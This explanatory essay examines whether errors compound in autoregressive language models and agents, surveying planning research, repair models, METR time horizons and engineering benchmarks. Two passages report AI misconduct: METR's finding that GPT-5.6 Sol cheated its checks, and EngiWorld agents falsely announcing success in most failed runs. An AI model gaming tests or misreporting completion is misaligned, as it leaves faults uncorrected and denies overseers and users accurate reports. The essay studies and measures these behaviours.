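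The low global scores are better evidence for short-sightedness, although many global rules also require accurate counting. Each response was limited to 512 tokens, which left little room to plan or to count words in a draft. Many failures were near misses. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked for a text in which every word ends in "-ly" and wrote a fluent sentence in which only "flows" broke the rule.

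### Planning a rhyme

Low scores can't show whether a model failed to look ahead or looked ahead and made a mistake. Researchers can investigate which happened by examining and changing the model's internal activity.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a rhyming couplet. The model received a first line ending in "grab it" and wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features are patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular concepts. The features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

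They then suppressed the feature for "rabbit", and the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a line that led naturally to "green", although the word doesn't rhyme. The change affected the words before the ending as well as the ending itself, so the model was using the planned word to choose earlier ones.

This is direct evidence that a model writing left to right can plan the ending before it writes the beginning. The plan covered only one line, though, and many words would have worked.

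Not every model plans this way. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2025) found that Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model, improvised its rhymes on the same task. On short programming problems, it sometimes planned and sometimes improvised. Both models predict the next token, so next-token prediction alone does not determine whether a model plans.

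### Is left-to-right order to blame?

The order of information can matter even when a model reads the prompt. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) describes a small GPT-2 model that receives a puzzle's current position first and its goal second. Each token can use information only from earlier tokens, so the model processes the position without information about the goal and can combine the two only in later tokens.

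Sudoku is a clearer test because a model can fill in the cells in any order. In *Beyond Autoregression*, Ye, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model that solved every test puzzle, while an autoregressive model solved 20.7%. By itself, this looks like strong evidence against left-to-right generation.

In *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best*, Kim, Shah and colleagues (2025) found that the diffusion model's advantage depends on how it chooses the next cell. When their model filled in cells in random order, it solved fewer than 7% of puzzles. When it always chose a cell where one digit was clearly more likely than any other, the same trained model solved about 90%.

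An autoregressive model can also fill in cells in a good order if each step gives a cell's position along with its digit. The model still generates tokens from left to right, but the cells can come in any order. In *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) trained a model on the steps of a conventional solver, which first fills in the cells it can deduce. The model completely solved 94.2% of new Sudokus. Models trained without a logical order failed to learn the task. The same approach solved 92% of zebra puzzles.

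Left-to-right generation is therefore a handicap mainly when the output format requires a model to give values before it can work them out. Writing out the reasoning first avoids this problem.

Filling cells in a good order works when the solver can deduce at least one remaining cell at each step. In satisfiability problems near the critical ratio, a solver often can't deduce the next value, so it has to guess, follow the consequences and go back if the guess fails. Like an autoregressive model that can't revise its answer, a diffusion model that can't change a filled cell can't undo a wrong guess.

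## Do errors accumulate over long tasks or get corrected?

LeCun's compounding formula assumes that a language model's errors are independent and permanent, so the model needs every guess to be right. Experiments on long tasks can test both assumptions.

### A model with repairs

Suppose each step of a job introduces a fault with probability e, and at every later step the agent repairs each remaining fault with probability r. A fault that is j steps old is still there with probability (1 − r)ʲ, so the chance of faultless work after n steps is:

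P(no faults) = (1 − e) × (1 − e(1 − r)) × (1 − e(1 − r)²) × … × (1 − e(1 − r)ⁿ⁻¹)

If r is zero, every factor equals 1 − e, and the product is LeCun's formula. With e at 1%, the results are:

| Steps | No repairs | r = 1% | r = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 94% |
| 100 | 37% | 53% | 90% |
| 200 | 13% | 42% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

Without repairs, the chance of success falls towards zero as the task gets longer. With any constant chance of repair, it levels off at roughly exp(−e/r), where e is the error rate and r is the repair rate, so halving the error rate helps about as much as doubling the repair rate.

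Treating r as constant is the weak point, because an agent can't deliberately repair a fault it hasn't noticed. Suppose one fault in ten escapes every test, and the agent has a 10% chance of repairing each of the others at every step. The chance of success is then about 75% after 200 steps and 34% after 1,000, and it keeps falling exponentially as the faults that escape testing accumulate.

Miranda proposes measuring success at different output lengths in systems with a strict verifier, such as Lean, to find out which curve real systems follow. If the curve for recoverable errors fits best, he argues, the important difference is between models with and without a verifier, and it would be wrong to conclude that autoregressive models should be abandoned. His May 2026 post describes the test but includes no results.

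### Replies to LeCun

A model trained to imitate text may not notice its own errors. The blog post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* quotes a defender of LeCun who uses chess commentary as an example. A model may write that a queen was captured when it wasn't. Chess books rarely make that mistake, so the model has seen few examples of how to continue after it and treats the capture as real. The defender thought that learning to recover would take an enormous collection of model mistakes with corrections, which was unlikely ever to exist.

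One commenter replied that models writing out their working sometimes reach a wrong answer and then correct it. The chance of a wrong final answer can therefore fall as the text gets longer. The defender conceded this but then argued that any mismatch between a model and human writers makes the model's long outputs exponentially less probable as human text. That may well be true, but improbable text can still be correct, as a valid proof that no human would have written would be.

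The lack of a collection of mistakes to train on also matters less than it did in 2023, because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on its own attempts, including those in which it made a mistake and recovered.

Sawtell-Rickson gave a small Llama 3 model the false opening "Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of Apple", and the model generated text that disputed the statement and named Facebook instead. In other runs it continued as if the statement were true, which would be the right behaviour in a story. The example shows that a model can correct an error without a checker, but not how often this happens.

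### Carrying out a plan that someone else made

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) measured how the error rate changes during a long task. To test execution alone, it gave each model the plan and all the knowledge required. The knowledge was a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. The plan was one or more of those words, named in the prompt at each turn, and the model had to look up their values and add them to a running total.

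If accuracy per step is a constant p and errors are permanent, the number of steps a model can complete with a success rate of s is:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

LeCun's assumptions also imply that small gains in accuracy can be very valuable. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% hardly changes the score on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer.

When Qwen3-32B answered without written working in the experiment, though, its accuracy on individual turns declined as the conversation went on. It was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no mistake fell below half within 15 turns.

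To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, smaller models were less accurate than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 largely avoided this decline. But the more errors the history contained, the more new ones the models made, and larger size did not reduce this effect, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. A model that has learned to continue text plausibly may continue a history full of mistakes with more mistakes.

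This effect is worse than LeCun assumed, since he treated errors as independent. It is also the most direct evidence against next-token prediction, but it disappeared in reasoning models. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when all were right. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may train a model to produce the right answer rather than a likely continuation, or that the model may work on each turn afresh because the system removes its old reasoning from the conversation. Deleting old turns also helped models that didn't reason. Telling models to recheck their earlier totals was less reliable, because the checking used up their context and introduced new arithmetic errors.

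Reasoning also let models complete more steps in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six values without it. Among models using reasoning, at a required accuracy of 80%, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 120 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and GPT-5 2,176.

A spreadsheet could do this task perfectly, and real work rarely comes with a plan, so Sinha and colleagues also read records of failed agents on three more realistic benchmarks. They judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning, such as an agent repeating a search that had already failed. They acknowledge that these judgments are subjective.

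### A million steps without an error

If a record of past mistakes leads a model to make new ones, a harness can withhold the record. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this approach on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle where Apple's researchers had seen models fail at about eight disks. Their system, MAKER, solved it with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length.

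MAKER works like this:

1. A program makes a separate call to the model for every move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and nothing else.
2. The model answers with the next move and the position that results from it.
3. The program discards any answer that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens.
4. It keeps asking until one answer has three more votes than any other, and passes the winning position to the next call.

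Suppose a single answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case for a vote. If an answer needs a lead of k votes to win, the chance that the right one wins is:

P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

If each answer has a 99.9% chance of being right, taking one answer per move would produce about a thousand errors over the whole puzzle. Requiring a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of getting every move right, and requiring a lead of three gives a 99.9% chance. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer puzzle would need only a few more votes per move.

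The calculation assumes that errors are independent. In a trial on 10,000 randomly chosen positions, two runs never erred on the same one. In the full puzzle, however, some moves were unusually error-prone for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding odd-looking answers, such as very long ones, helped because the error rate rose from around one in a thousand to about one in ten once an answer passed 700 tokens.

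The Tower of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The position of the disks contains all the information needed for the next call. Meyerson and colleagues also included a solution strategy in every prompt. Under that strategy, each position has one correct move, so correct answers match exactly and count as votes for the same move. They acknowledge that finding a good way to split a task is a separate problem. Voting on longer sequences of moves makes the required computation grow exponentially, because whole sequences rarely match.

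Designing a bracket has none of these advantages. Votes would be split between two good designs, and a misreading of the drawing would win if most of the calls shared it. The bracket's requirements are also coupled, so the steps can't be handled separately. MAKER shows that a model with a persistent error rate can complete a very long exact task, but it doesn't provide a way to turn a design problem into a million separate questions with one answer each.

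### Half-lives for agents

Most long tasks don't consist of identical steps. METR instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a human, and a model's time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter than those for 50%.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2025), proposes a simple explanation, that an agent has a constant chance of failing, or hazard, for each minute the task would take a human. Its success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. This is LeCun's curve with minutes in place of tokens. A constant hazard would make sense if a task were a chain of subtasks and failing any one of them meant failing the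 whole task.

If h is the 50% horizon, the horizon for a success rate of s is h × ln(s) / ln(0.5). For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, this gives:

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours |
| 99% | 9 minutes |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds |

An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person a long day might be reliable only on tasks that take a person a few minutes.

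Ord withdrew the constant hazard rate in February 2026, after a new analysis fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, whose extra parameter, k, describes how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is lower. As Ord explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, k was below 1 for every model, near 0.6 for most of them, and about 0.37 for humans. With a k of 0.6, the ten-hour agent would succeed on about 20% of forty-hour tasks, rather than 6%, but its 99% horizon would shrink from 9 minutes to about 30 seconds.

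METR uses a third curve, which fits about as well and puts the 99% horizon 20 times higher than the Weibull curve does. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are very uncertain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* doesn't report them, because measuring them would take many more tasks, mostly very short ones.

### What the curves can't show

Differences between tasks can make the overall hazard fall over time even if agents never recover from mistakes. Suppose an agent starts equal numbers of two kinds of task, and each hour it fails 50% of the remaining attempts on one kind and 5% on the other. In the first hour, 27.5% of all attempts fail. By the sixth hour, nearly all the remaining attempts are on the easier kind, and only about 7% fail. The overall hazard has fallen by about three quarters, although it stayed constant for each kind of task.

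*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves like METR's can't distinguish these explanations. Even when a curve appears to show a falling hazard, the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising.

Repeated attempts at the same task help show whether failures vary by chance or depend on the task. Two independent attempts both succeed a quarter of the time if every task has a 50% success rate, but half the time if half the tasks always succeed and the rest always fail. Actual performance seems to fall between these cases. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks near its horizon, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

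In Zhao's model, the chance of two successes on a task of length t equals the chance of one success on a task of length 2^(1/k) × t. With a constant hazard, succeeding twice on a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once on a two-hour task. If the hazard rises during a task, the equivalent single task is shorter than two hours.

Zhao applied this to METR's records and found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. In the older of two data sets, the five strongest models showed evidence of a rising one. In the newer set, that result held for most of the strongest models across all tasks, but for none when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The method assumes that attempts are independent and that the mix of difficulty is the same at every task length.

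Even a rising hazard would not prove that errors compound, because a four-hour task may be more than twice as hard for an agent as a two-hour one for reasons unrelated to earlier mistakes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI barely increases between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, but climbs steadily outside that range. Human time is therefore an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Zhao argues that a proper test would need the same task at several lengths. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) comes closer to such a test by following agents step by step. It reports that the risk of failure accelerated, with success collapsing in as few as 16 self-directed steps in one setting.

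The task-length data have become harder to use as models improve. METR (2026) uses only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and a few failures on very easy tasks can distort the fitted curve. When METR's analyst changed Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the model's success rate had risen, and the 80% horizon almost doubled.

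Cheating can matter even more. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. According to R&D World, the model's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not endorse either number. An agent that learns to pass a check without doing the work will score well on that check but leave the fault uncorrected.

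### A compiler written by parallel agents

Both halves of the repair model apply to large programs, since agents introduce faults for weeks and tests expose some of them. A compiler, which translates source code into instructions for a processor, is a demanding example because it has to reproduce behaviour that a language standard and older compilers have already defined. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic describes one in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026). Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions, for about $20,000.

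The compiler could build the Linux kernel for three processor families, and it passed 99% of the tests in most of the standard suites Carlini tried. That score counts each requirement separately, and a compiler that fails one test in a hundred could still translate many programs wrongly.

Splitting the work mattered here too. While the tests were small programs, each agent could work on a different failure. The Linux kernel was a single test, so all the agents hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then used GCC, an established compiler, to compile a random selection of the kernel's files and used the new compiler for the rest. If the kernel failed, the fault was in the files the new compiler had handled, and different agents could fix bugs in different files. The method required a finished compiler to compare against, and someone building a new kind of machine would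 have no equivalent.

Some problems remained. The compiler relied on GCC to produce some 16-bit code that Linux needs to start on x86 processors. Its own assembler and linker, which turn its output into a finished program, were still buggy. The programs it produced ran more slowly than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off.

Towards the end, new features and bug fixes often broke things that had worked before. The repair model can include this by giving each repair a probability b of introducing a new fault. The average number of faults then settles at e / (r × (1 − b)). With e at 1% and r at 10%, the average is 0.1 if repairs never introduce faults and 1.0 if nine in ten do. If every repair introduces a new fault, the average keeps growing, however good the tests are at finding faults.

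## How well agents meet engineering requirements

An agent that designs a bracket, a circuit board or a control system usually has no finished version to compare its work with, unlike the agents that wrote Carlini's compiler. Several benchmarks from 2026 measure how often such agents meet every requirement.

### EngiWorld

The broadest benchmark is EngiWorld, which Gao and colleagues released in October. Its 1,301 tasks cover mechanical design, simulation, machining, buildings, electronics and 3D graphics, in programs such as SolidWorks, Abaqus and KiCad. In about half of the tasks, the agent types commands and writes scripts. In the rest, it looks at screenshots and operates a mouse and keyboard. Most tasks give no partial credit, so the overall score, out of 100, is close to the percentage of tasks in which the agent meets every requirement.

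To limit the cost, the team gave seven models the same 306 tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 44.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol 38.6, and none of the others scored above 26.3. All seven models solved 30 of the tasks, and none of them scored any points on 129. The leaders' scores varied widely by type of task:

| Type of task | Tasks | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in one named program | 175 | 50.3 | 44.6 |
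| Choose a suitable program first | 28 | 25.0 | 17.9 |
| Build a model from a drawing | 36 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Optimise a design | 33 | 32.8 | 36.4 |
| Pass work through several named programs | 24 | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| Solve a problem with any software | 10 | 50.0 | 40.0 |

Gao and colleagues compared each type of task with ordinary tasks for the same model, program and interface. This comparison was needed because tasks with drawings happen to use programs that agents handle well, which makes them look easy here. Agents achieved 68% of their ordinary-task score when they had to read a drawing, 64% when they had to optimise a design, 30% when they had to choose the program, and 11% when they had to coordinate several programs. Across all seven models, 6 of the 168 runs with several named programs succeeded.

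Of the 231 optimisation runs, 169 (73%) scored zero, mostly because the design broke a constraint and so got no credit for quality. A positive score does not always mean an improvement. Gemini 3.7 Flash raised the score of one circuit-board layout from 0.647 to 0.982, but on a task to shape a curved surface, it submitted a valid surface that scored 0.804, when the starting surface would have scored 0.880.

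Some of the low scores reflect trouble operating the software. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 48.3 on command-line tasks, almost the same as Claude Opus 5, but solved only three of the 148 tasks that required a mouse and screen. Running out of turns accounted for 55% of all failures on those 148 tasks. The command-line scores are a fairer measure of whether models can meet engineering requirements, though no model reached 50 on the command-line tasks.

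The checkers probably rejected few good designs, since they accepted all 85 alternative solutions in an audit. The audit gives weaker evidence that they catch bad designs, because all 42 flawed submissions it lists were either empty or reports without the files, and a subtly wrong part is much harder to catch. The test did not include Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or later models, so current scores are probably higher.

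### The same designs without the prescribed steps

In ten of EngiWorld's tasks, the agent has to make an enclosure or mount for a circuit board by a prescribed method. It must extract the board's dimensions in KiCad, build the enclosure in OpenSCAD, assemble the parts and check their clearances in FreeCAD, and render the result in Blender. It must deliver 18 files, including intermediate results, reports and a log of the tools it used.

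Gao and colleagues wrote a second version of each task with the same design target but no prescribed steps. In this version, the agent starts with no engineering software installed, can use any tools in any order, and delivers a single 3D file. The main test included both versions of four designs. Agents failed all 28 runs with prescribed steps but succeeded in 13 of the 28 runs without them.

One of the four designs is a mount for the board used to calibrate a thermal camera. It needs a tray, a separate lid, four standoffs, and at least 99% clear openings over two heaters. When the models had to follow prescribed steps, Gemini 3.7 Flash submitted a tool log of 478 bytes, but the required minimum was 500, and Qwen3.8 Max ran out of turns before writing the log. Both runs failed before the checker reached the geometry. When they could choose their own method, both models wrote FreeCAD scripts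 and produced mounts that passed, in 41 and 30 turns.

The models could often produce an exact result using their own method, but not when the specification prescribed the method. A prescribed method adds many more requirements. If failures were independent, an agent would need to get each of 18 files right about 96% of the time to get all of them right in half of its runs. The files also depend on one another. One agent delivered all 18 but misnamed a table column, so the checker couldn't read the diameter of a hole and stopped.

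No customer would reject a mount because its log was 22 bytes too short, but other procedural rules have a purpose. A colleague's program may look for that exact column name, and a company may need the intermediate files to revise the design later. For such jobs, zero out of 28 is a real failure. The comparison can't show which rule caused the most failures, because the second version dropped the named programs, their order and most of the files all at once, and because it covers only four designs.

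Models could choose their own method but still failed some geometric requirements. No model solved either version of the voltage regulator enclosure task, in which a column must come within 0.1 mm of one chip while the lid stays clear of other components. GPT-5.6 Sol's camera mount failed because 3.70 mm³ of material remained in a hole, and the tolerance was 0.1 mm³.

### Declaring success too early

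When the strongest models failed, the run usually ended with the model announcing that it had finished. This happened in 162 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 186 failed runs (87%) and 124 of Claude Opus 5's 167 (74%). The figure for Gemini 3.7 Flash was 40%, mainly because it often ran out of turns first.

How often an announcement of success is true matters more to someone who receives the files. GPT-5.6 Sol scored above zero in only about 120 runs, so it was wrong more often than right when it declared a task complete. Claude Opus 5 was wrong nearly half the time when it did so. Across all seven models, agents declared failure at the end of only 48 of 1,506 failed runs.

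Most of these false announcements involved wrong geometry or mismatched stages of work. One agent cut a channel into the wrong face of a lid. Another gave a mounting hole a role that contradicted the circuit board, then reported that it had met every requirement. The same problem occurs with simpler parts. Rodrigues and colleagues found that 56 of 151 failed attempts produced a valid solid that broke the specification.

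### From code that runs to parts that fit

A design can also fail at different stages, and tests that stop at an early stage make models look much better. In most text-to-CAD tests (CAD is computer-aided design), a model writes a program that generates a 3D shape. Dong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE*, set 106 designs, such as chairs, tables and card holders, many of them with several components. A design must pass five checks:

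- The program runs and exports a file.
- The solids are closed and do not overlap.
- The right components are present.
- They connect in the right way.
- Another model, looking at engineering drawings, judges that the object would work.

MUSE first appeared in May 2026, and a later revision added GPT-6 Astra. Each model had one attempt per design:

| Model | Program runs | Valid geometry | Passes every check |
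|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99% | 90% | 58% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77% | 66% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 58% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 57% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 13% | 2% |

GPT-6 Astra's programs almost never crashed, but 42% of its designs failed at least one check. This was still a large improvement over GPT-5.5, achieved without any feedback or second try. Fit remained a weakness. In joints that the checker could measure, GPT-6 Astra's clearances differed from the reference by a third of a millimetre on average, enough to make a tight joint loose or impossible to assemble. Nobody manufactured the designs, so passing the last check means only that another model rated a drawing as acceptable.

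The drop is steeper with older models and stricter dimensions. *CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, one attempt at each of 300 parts. Of the 2,400 programs, 1,030 produced a valid solid, and 432 of those met the stated dimensions and basic manufacturing rules, such as a minimum wall thickness. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 30% of its parts meeting all of these requirements.

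The models were much better at changing an existing part than at creating one, but their success depended on how the part was built. In one set of edits, each request changed either the length of a feature or the radius of its outline. When the feature was an independent body, 247 of 248 edits succeeded. When the part's construction involved joining, cutting or several bodies, the success rate fell to between 40% and 46%. Those parts may have been harder in other ways, but the drop is the clearest evidence in these benchmarks that dependence between features matters more than the wording of the request.

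Coupling can also introduce faults that a test at a single setting misses. One generated program wrongly tied the position of the bolt holes and the base of a cone to the radius of a flange. At the smallest radius, the simulated stress was 3.43 megapascals, compared with 1.15 in the correct part. To catch such faults, Singh and colleagues rebuilt each part at several settings.

They also simulated the parts under load. Models that got more parts to the simulation stage were no more likely to match the reference part's behaviour. Gemini 3 Flash did best, but matched it in only 46% of the comparable cases. The test penalises large differences in either direction, so a part stronger than the reference could also fail.

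The gap between designs that look right and designs that work is widest for mechanisms. *CAD-bench* reports that agents built a right-angle gearbox in 96.9% of attempts but averaged 4.0% on the full functional score, which is based on checks such as a physics simulation of moving parts. Agents can still design some working mechanisms. *Can It Actually Work?* (2026) reports that four newer models, which could test and revise their designs, solved 34 of 46 mechanism tasks between them.

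### Models of whole machines

Engineers often simulate a machine before they build it. In the program Simulink, they do this by connecting blocks that represent motors, batteries, controllers and other components. *SimuVerity* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested agents on building 101 Simulink models in ten fields, from robotics to biomedical systems. One task was to model an aircraft with tilting rotors that could hover, carry different payloads and change to forward flight in wind. The flight path had to result from the simulated forces, so agents could not play back a prepared path.

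A model first has to exist, then run, then qualify by having the required components and connections and producing usable results. Only then does it receive a score for up to six qualities, such as accuracy and recovery from disturbances:

| Agent | Delivered | Runs | Qualifies | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 95% | 86% | 77% | 42.9 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 99% | 95% | 76% | 41.7 |
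| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code | 97% | 88% | 61% | 28.4 |

The overall score combines the qualities by multiplication, so one serious weakness pulls down the whole result. It is not a success rate. With two equally weighted qualities scored at 90 and 10, the method gives √(90 × 10) = 30, while an ordinary average gives 50. Strict marking alone does not explain the low scores, because the experts' own models averaged 96.0. Two engineers who rated 30 of the agents' models without seeing the scores also ranked them in nearly the same order as the scores did.

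Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a good model has to resemble the expert's reference model. Among 95 models built by Claude Opus 4.8, half of the 24 best resembled it only partly or had a different structure, while seven that closely resembled it scored zero. These results are a reason for caution about tests that compare shapes. In one test in *RealCADBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 in Codex generated usable files for all 25 assemblies, but their surfaces overlapped with the reference by only about 12%. A low overlap can mean that an assembly is badly wrong or only that a part is slightly out of place.

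Claude Opus 4.8 relied heavily on running its own simulations. On ten tasks where it normally did well, its average score fell from 78.5 to 7.9 when it could build and compile models but not simulate them. Choosing tasks with good scores exaggerates the drop somewhat, because some of those scores were probably lucky, but luck can't explain a difference this large.

### Chip design

Chip designers already depend on automatic checkers, because they can't patch a faulty chip after manufacture the way programmers patch software. They describe a circuit in code, simulate it, and use other programs to turn it into a physical layout. *CLOSER-Bench* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) expresses the requirements as a product of seven pass-or-fail checks, so a circuit must pass all seven. These include checks that the circuit computes the right results, that signals arrive on time, and that the layout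 obeys the factory's rules and matches the intended circuit.

Testing the circuit's behaviour, known as verification, is especially hard. A circuit with n bits of memory can be in up to 2ⁿ states, so doubling the memory squares the number of states. Matt Graham of Cadence, one of the three leading makers of chip-design software, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that verification "grows exponentially". In February, Cadence presented its ChipStack agents as a kind of junior engineer for this work.

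By summer, all three companies were advertising agents that could work more independently. In June, Cadence announced a "fully autonomous virtual engineer" built on its existing design tools (Evertiq, *Cadence unveils fully autonomous virtual engineer for chip design*, 2026). In July, Synopsys claimed that its new verification agent could reach a validated design up to 50 times faster, and Siemens added agents that check their own work (Burke, *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC*, 2026). Synopsys (2026) also advertised teams of agents that run design, verification and debugging.

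Downing (2026) writes in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* that the new agents "all answer to older tools". This is close to the arrangement Kambhampati recommends, in which a separate checker judges what a model proposes. The vendors' claims are still unproven. "Up to 50 times faster" is a best case that Synopsys chose, and it does not measure how many faults the agent missed.

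Independent tests cover general-purpose agents, which may do better or worse than the vendors' products. *HWE-Bench* (2026) tested agents on 417 real bugs from six hardware projects. The best agent fixed 70.7% of all the bugs, including over 90% of those in small processor cores but less than 65% of those in complex systems that combine many components on one chip. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026) tested 11 models on physical layout and found that they did much better on the concepts than on carrying out the work with real tools. But Zhou and colleagues cite a 2026 demonstration by a team called Verkor, in which an agent turned a short specification into a processor layout that met its timing requirements.

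Agents do worst when they have to write the tests themselves. *DVBench* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this in November with some of the newest models in any of these benchmarks. An agent receives a circuit's specification but not its code, and must write a complete set of tests for the circuit. The tests have to accept the correct circuit, exercise enough of it, predict its outputs exactly, and detect faults that experts planted in ten altered versions. GPT-6 Astra in Codex succeeded on 20 of 95 tasks (21%), and Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code on 16 (17%).

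Tests with high coverage, meaning that they exercise most of the circuit, didn't always catch the faults. One altered circuit stores a queue of values but drops any value that repeats the one before it. A test can exercise every part of the queue and still miss this fault if it never sends the same value twice in a row. Experts wrote working tests for all 95 tasks, so the tasks are feasible. However, the agents worked without the coverage scores that engineers normally use to find gaps, so the results may understate what the same models could do in practice.

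In a small experiment, Zhou and colleagues compared repair with testing on the same circuit. Three agents each repaired a known bug in both attempts. When they had to write tests to reveal 17 hidden faults, GPT-5.6 in Codex found all 17, a second agent found one, and the third rejected the correct circuit. Each agent attempted the testing task only once, so this is weak evidence about which model is best, but it shows that agents that do equally well at a repair can differ widely at testing.

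This matters for any loop in which an agent tests its own repairs. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) points out that rerunning tests after a repair shows only that the design passes those tests. In DVBench, Qian and colleagues traced many failures to gaps that appeared before the agent wrote any test code. The agent's initial list of the circuit's features left out some that the specification described, and its test plans then left them out too.

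## What tools, feedback and harnesses add

A harness can supply the tests that the agents in DVBench left out of their plans, run them and return the measurements. To measure how much this helps, an experiment has to keep the model the same and change the harness.

### A harness for mechanisms

FunCADBench, the benchmark in *Can It Actually Work?*, asks for 46 kinds of mechanism, from scissors and clamps to alarm clocks and coin sorters. Each request describes what the mechanism must do and leaves its construction open. This makes testing awkward, because one valid alarm clock may need someone to wind a spring and another may need someone to lift a weight. The benchmark's harness handles this in a loop:

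1. One agent, the constructor, writes a program that generates the parts. It also states how the parts connect and how a person operates the mechanism.
2. A second agent takes a list of tests, which is the same for every design of that kind, and fits it to this design. For example, it identifies which part to turn and which part's movement to measure. It can't change the design.
3. A program simulates the forces and motion and checks whether any parts overlap.
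4. The harness returns the result of each test, with the measured values and any errors.
5. The constructor revises the design, and the harness reruns every test, including those that the previous version passed.

Testing the whole sequence exposed a fault in one of Claude Fable 5.1's grippers. The gripper held its workpiece the first time, but the piece tipped over after release, and the jaws closed on nothing on the second attempt. The harness reported a grip of 0 newtons, where the test required 10. Fable widened the pads and the support and lowered the limit on the operating force, and the second grip then reached 14.4 newtons.

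GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 each attempted all 46 mechanisms once in every setting:

| What the constructor received | GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements only | 1 | 3 |
| Requirements and a simulator | 8 | 10 |
| Full harness, but only pass-or-fail results | 0 | 8 |
| Full harness | 22 | 19 |

Access to a simulator added seven mechanisms to each model's total, and the full harness added another 14 for Astra and nine for Grok. With only the simulator, the agents chose their own tests and often left part of the request untested. Astra simulated a clock's timekeeping for ten minutes and tested its striker separately, but it never set the alarm and waited for it to go off. In the finished clock, the hour wheel collided with the alarm lever. Grok tested a ratchet screwdriver under load, got invalid numbers, and switched to a much shorter test that no longer checked whether the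 screwdriver worked.

Astra's score of zero with pass-or-fail results is misleading, because it stopped early and delivered partial results in 43 of the 46 runs, typically with more than two of its three hours left. Grok usually kept working until its time ran out, and it solved eight. The pass-or-fail setting also hid the measurements from the agents' own simulations, which agents with only the simulator could read, so it doesn't isolate the value of the test list. It does show that reliable pass-or-fail results are of limited use to an agent that can't tell what went wrong. Detailed criticism had not helped GPT-4 colour graphs, but a mechanism can fail in many more ways than a graph colouring.

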